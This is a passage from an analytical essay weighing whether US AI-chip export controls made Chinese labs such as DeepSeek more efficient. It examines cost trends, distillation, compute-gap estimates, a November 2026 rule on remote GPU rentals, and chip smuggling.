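Amodei argued that V3's low cost needed no special explanation, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly everywhere. In a 2020 paper, his team had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.68 a year. In January 2025 he guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year, including gains from better hardware. American labs, which faced no export controls, were also cutting prices. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much.

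On that trend, a model trained a year after its American rivals should cost about a quarter as much. Amodei also judged V3 to be worse than those rivals by about a factor of two in compute, which halves the expected cost again, to about an eighth. DeepSeek's published cost for V3 was $5.576 million, and eight times that is about $45 million. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If it cost $45 million or less, V3 was on the trend or behind it.

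The answer depends heavily on Amodei's guess about the trend. At 1.68 times a year, the expected saving is only about 3.4 times, and V3 would be ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $19 million. The factor of two is also his own judgment of a competitor's model. Anthropic favors the controls, and Amodei wrote the essay to defend them, so his finding that they had not been "the main factor" in DeepSeek's innovation suited his case.

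Even if V3's efficiency was on trend, the controls may have helped DeepSeek achieve it. In the July 2024 interview, Liang estimated that China's best labs needed about four times as much compute as the world's best for the same results. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another to less efficient use of data. If he was right, the shortage had not yet made Chinese labs unusually efficient 21 months after the controls began, and DeepSeek then caught up very quickly. Scarcity could explain that, but so could published research, distillation and DeepSeek's ambition to reach the frontier.

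### The estimate of four to seven times

The case that Chinese labs have since moved ahead in efficiency rests mainly on Azhar and Petrovic's estimate that the labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling trends predict. The two inferred this from the difference between how far China trails in compute and how far it trails in models. Although they had spent a week visiting 14 AI and robotics organizations in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, including DeepSeek and 01.AI, they did not measure any lab's efficiency.

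Azhar and Petrovic estimated that by the end of 2025, Chinese labs had access to about as much compute as American labs had two years earlier. They assumed that China used half of its compute to serve users, which left about as much for training as American labs had in mid-2023. If capability depended only on the amount of compute and data, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind. Azhar and Petrovic put the actual lag at six to eight months (the eight-month figure came from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards) and attributed the difference to efficiency.

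Suppose that American training compute grows 2.5 times a year and that Chinese labs are two and a half years behind in compute. If their models trail by six months, efficiency has to make up for two years of growth, or a factor of about six. If the models trail by 18 months, it has to make up for only one year, or a factor of 2.5. The efficiency gain required therefore depends heavily on how far the models trail. In the leaked minutes, DeepSeek put its own lag at 12 to 18 months.

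Anything else that makes Chinese models better than expected would also be counted as efficiency. If the labs had twice as much training compute as Azhar and Petrovic counted, perhaps because of smuggled chips, the estimate would fall to between 2 and 3.5 times. The estimate could also be too high if labs gamed the benchmarks, which Azhar and Petrovic warn is possible. On the other hand, five labs dominate training compute in the US, while China's is split among many companies, so a single Chinese lab may be more efficient than the national totals imply.

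The calculation also treats training efficiency as roughly constant, although it is rising everywhere. A Chinese model that matches the American models of six to eight months ago only has to beat the methods that American labs used then. If efficiency rises fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, it rises by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over that period. Chinese labs would then be roughly 1.6 to 3.5 times as efficient as American labs are now, which is still an advantage but a much smaller one.

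The estimate also doesn't show what caused the efficiency. Azhar and Petrovic credited scarcity and compared Chinese labs to Toyota, which learned to make cars cheaply when steel was expensive and capital was scarce. But Toyota was responding to high costs, so the comparison fits a shortage of money at least as well as a ban on chips. Azhar and Petrovic also emphasized fierce competition and open publishing, which spread DeepSeek's latent attention to other Chinese labs within about a year. Lambert gave more credit to culture and talent, including the many students who work on the models and researchers' willingness to do unglamorous work.

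### Distillation

Distillation could explain a good part of the apparent efficiency. A lab that trains on a stronger model's outputs benefits from compute that its rival paid for, and Azhar and Petrovic leave that compute out of their calculation.

Epoch AI guessed that distillation could cut the compute a lab needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold, but called the evidence patchy. In one of its examples, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, partly thanks to distillation. Developers can distill DeepSeek's R1 with only about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI thought MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens from them.

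A several-fold saving could account for most of Azhar and Petrovic's estimate. But Epoch AI doubted that distillation was the whole explanation, because a model usually also needs large-scale training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

The controls may have encouraged distillation, since a lab short of chips has more reason to use it. But distillation works only if another lab has already trained a stronger model and lets outsiders use it. Epoch AI noted that the leading labs could keep their best models to themselves.

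## Whether efficient Chinese labs defeat the purpose of the controls

Critics of the export controls go further than Lee. They argue that Washington meant to hold Chinese AI back, but the policy failed or even helped China because the shortage of chips made Chinese labs efficient. This is right only if the efficiency is worth at least as much to China as the compute that the controls took away.

### The case that the controls backfired

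One of the best versions of the argument is Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), which appeared days after DeepSeek's reasoning model shook the stock market. It argues that a lab with plenty of compute has little reason to use it carefully. DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not reach the top by adding more chips, so they looked for better ways to train. Brookings also considered it inevitable that China would one day make leading chips of its own. China would then have abundant compute as well as the methods it had developed when compute was scarce.

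This argument is stronger than the claim that DeepSeek had already caught up, because it could still be right even if Chinese labs lag today. But it depends on China keeping its advantage in methods until its chips are good enough, which could take many years. A later Brookings article says that China's top models still trail American ones by several months or more.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, argued in October 2025 that the controls were steering Chinese AI toward efficiency instead of slowing it down. Its main example was DeepSeek-OCR, a model that stores text as compressed images. The model recovered the text with 97% accuracy at tenfold compression and about 60% at twentyfold. The group reasoned that if DeepSeek could consistently get 10 to 20 times as much performance from limited hardware, a gap in raw compute would matter far less.

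DeepSeek-OCR does not show that DeepSeek can do this consistently. Its tenfold saving applies to reading documents, not to training models, and at twentyfold compression it gets about two-fifths of the text wrong. DeepSeek also published the method, so American labs can use it.

### The separate argument about Chinese chips

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, makes a different argument that people often confuse with Lee's. He says the controls encourage China to build its own AI chips, and that the US would do better to keep China dependent on American ones. Nvidia would earn a great deal from those sales. Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineering professor with no such stake, agrees that the controls have this effect. His *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025) argued that the controls had turned chips into a matter of national pride and set off a wave of Chinese investment.

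Huang's argument is about the supply of chips, while Lee's is about how well labs use them. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could thrive or struggle to make enough chips regardless of how efficient Chinese labs become.

The controls have probably helped Chinese chipmakers find customers, but how much is unclear. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects Beijing to create demand for Chinese chips whatever the US does, by telling state buyers what to purchase and restricting foreign chips. American sales would then add to China's compute without displacing Chinese chips. Beijing has told its big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips. Huang had predicted something similar, but the order also fits the institute's view that Beijing wants self-sufficiency regardless of US policy.

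The controls also cover chipmaking tools, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to meet the new demand. Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. They expected Huawei's chips to improve substantially by 2030, but thought the company was unlikely to catch up because the controls limit its most important ways of expanding.

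### Efficiency multiplies compute

The main reply to the backfire argument is that efficiency multiplies compute and does not replace it. China's effective compute relative to the US is the ratio of the two countries' compute times the ratio of their efficiency.

Azhar and Petrovic put America's lead in compute at almost eightfold and China's inferred efficiency advantage at four to seven times. Taken at face value, these figures give China about 50% to 90% of America's effective compute, compared with about 13% before adjusting for efficiency.

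But if American labs adopt the same methods and become equally efficient, China is back at one-eighth. If they adopt only enough to double their own efficiency, China has between a quarter and just under half. A chip shortage can therefore lead to real advances and still leave China far behind, because labs with more chips can run the improved methods on all of them.

US labs are unlikely to adopt every Chinese efficiency technique, or to do so immediately. Workarounds for slow links between chips are of little use to a lab with fast links. The leading lab also has no stronger model to distill, so Chinese labs would keep the part of their apparent efficiency that comes from distillation.

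Most of the published methods flow from China to the US. DeepSeek describes its designs in detail, whereas leading American labs have become more secretive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI published the design and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. American labs can combine DeepSeek's discoveries with their own, while DeepSeek has to rediscover what they keep secret or wait for a leak.

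### Reaching a capability and leading

Pilz and his coauthors explain why cheap models can spread without the leaders losing their lead. They define compute efficiency slightly differently, as performance per dollar spent on training compute, so it reflects cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. When it rises, any given level of performance costs less to reach, which they call the access effect, and any given budget buys a better model, which they call the performance effect.

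The access effect can be enormous. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the big spenders of 2021 had the same improvements and far larger budgets, so they could build systems that nobody could have built in 2017.

In the simplest version of the model, everyone's efficiency improves equally and spending stays constant. The largest investor reaches a new capability first, and by the time a smaller one reaches it, the largest has advanced further. A Chinese model that matches last year's best American model fits this prediction for a country with less compute. The match shows that China has reached the capability, but it is little evidence of whether China can lead.

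The delay may be short, and a very large gap in compute can look like a modest gap between models. If effective compute grows tenfold a year in both countries and China always has one-eighth as much as the United States, China would reach each American level about 11 months later. With half as much, it would be less than four months behind. The tenfold rate is an assumption, and at fivefold growth the 11 months would become more than 15.

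RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives another reason not to judge the controls by China's best models. Controls can affect a whole AI industry more easily than a single training run. A country can get enough chips to train a few impressive models but still have too few to run them for hundreds of millions of users or to let many labs experiment at once.

### When last year's capability is enough

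The backfire argument is more convincing in fields where being first doesn't matter much. Kumar listed network security, facial recognition, medical image analysis, driver assistance, logistics and robotics as fields where much simpler models are enough. China can build and run those models on its own chips.

Pilz and colleagues allow for a performance ceiling, where more compute no longer helps much. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a hundred times the compute would now barely improve accuracy. As the leaders approach a ceiling, the performance effect shrinks while the access effect continues, so smaller competitors catch up.

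The same reasoning applies to some military and security uses. If a model is good enough to help design a biological weapon, a better American model may offer little protection, because defense in that field may be much harder than attack. Controls meant to keep China from gaining any dangerous capability would then only delay it. But in contests such as trading or litigation, a small advantage can decide the result. Finding software flaws before an attacker does is probably more like a contest. Even if both sides have equally good models, the side with more compute can run more copies and run them faster.

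Kumar also thought the benefits of the most advanced models might be leveling off, which would mean every lab faced the ceiling. That looks doubtful a year later. In December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group was discussing whether models would soon be able to build their own successors without human help.

How much this counts against the controls depends on their aim, which their supporters also disagree about. American Compass' *Trump’s Reversal on AI Chips Is a Historic Blunder* says the objective is the largest possible lead in total computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says the policy lacks well-defined measures of success, and proposes compute as the main one. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but using it to judge the policy favors the policy, because rules that deny China chips would look successful even if Chinese models were just as useful.

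### The November 2026 rule

A US rule came closer to a test in late 2026. Chinese companies could not import banned chips, but until then they could generally rent them in data centers outside China. On November 16, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, filed a rule against such rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions.

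According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips anywhere in the world needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, well below the 2,048 GPUs on which DeepSeek trained V3. The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

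Two days later Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, discussed the rule with investors. Its president, Martin Lau, said that training the next version of its Hunyuan model would now take longer. "It sets everyone back in China," he said (Ganglani 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

Tencent is a much better test than 01.AI of whether chips or money is the constraint. Its capital spending that quarter was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), more than six times the figure a year earlier, and it still expected a delay. TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reports that Lau also said Tencent's compute efficiency was rising quickly every year and that it had trained its current model very efficiently. So he expected the loss of compute to slow training even at a company that was becoming more efficient.

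On inference, however, James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said he saw no impact on the company's cloud business, which mostly runs finished models, and that a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could do the work. Lau expected the controls to speed up China's chip industry over time. Lau's answers support the reply to Lee's claim on training and Huang's view on chips.

Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue had just grown 53% in a year, but Eddie Wu, its chief executive, suggested that cloud growth could slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering to 50% or more by 2028. He said it was too early to know how the rule would affect Alibaba's Qwen models, but that its own T-Head chips could already support training at very large scale. Production of those chips should increase in 2027 or 2028. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the stock market, so it has reason to praise the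 chips.

These were forecasts made within days of the rule. Data centers already serving Chinese customers have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Executives may also like to blame a late model on an outside cause. But Lau had little to gain from telling investors that his company's main AI project would be delayed, and neither company suggested that better engineering would cancel the effect.

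### How large the gap could become

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. It considers two policies. Under the transactional policy, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, it enforces the limits on rental, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell Nvidia's H200, a more advanced version of the H100, to China.

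| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 gap, from 6 times to 12. After that, the gap depends mostly on how many chips China can make, which is where Huang's argument would matter. If stricter controls moved China from slow to fast growth in chip production, the gap under the strict policy would end at 5 times, no larger than under the transactional policy with slow growth. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

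The efficiency advantage matters more as the compute gap narrows. If Chinese labs kept a fourfold advantage, they would have about a quarter of America's effective compute with a 17-fold gap, four-fifths with a fivefold gap, and more than America with a threefold gap. Brookings described this danger in 2025, but Chinese labs could keep that advantage only if American labs ignored published methods for years.

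If effective compute grows tenfold a year, doubling the gap adds less than four months to China's lag. The present debate centers on how much those months matter. Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls think that AI able to build better AI could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, in which case a few months could matter enormously. Huang and his allies expect AI to keep improving in the normal way, which would make a short lead matter less and lost sales matter more.

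Individual sites make the gap more concrete. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment on the buildings, then worked out how many Huawei chips that power could run. They put its computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power, and would still have eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of that range.

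Horinger still has about 40 times as much compute as the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. That is easily enough to build models that would have led the world in 2024, but far too little to match what an American lab can attempt in 2026. But the comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese companies also use chips elsewhere.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggled chips make it hard to judge the earlier controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. It used two methods, one based on chips that prosecutors and journalists reported missing from legitimate supply chains, and the other on the number of Chinese dealers and how much they sold. The results roughly agreed, but the 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much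 smuggling goes undetected.

Trade records are further evidence of this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

If the US had eight times as much compute as China, counting smuggled chips, and those chips made up a third of China's compute, smuggling would have cut the American lead by a third, from twelvefold to eightfold.

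China also has remote access to rented chips. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put this access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The new rule was meant to prevent much of that growth.

The US government also deliberately allowed many chip sales to China. China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20s between 2024 and April 2025. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking a quarter of the revenue, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*.

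Chinese labs built their best-known models under rules that were much looser in practice than a ban. This weakens the argument that the controls backfired, since labs with smuggled or rented chips had more compute and were less efficient than they appeared. It also makes the defense of the controls hard to disprove, because supporters can blame every good Chinese model on poor enforcement and fairly say that nobody has yet tried strict controls. But enforcement is part of the policy, and Brookings already listed the black market and remote access among the policy's weaknesses in January 2025.
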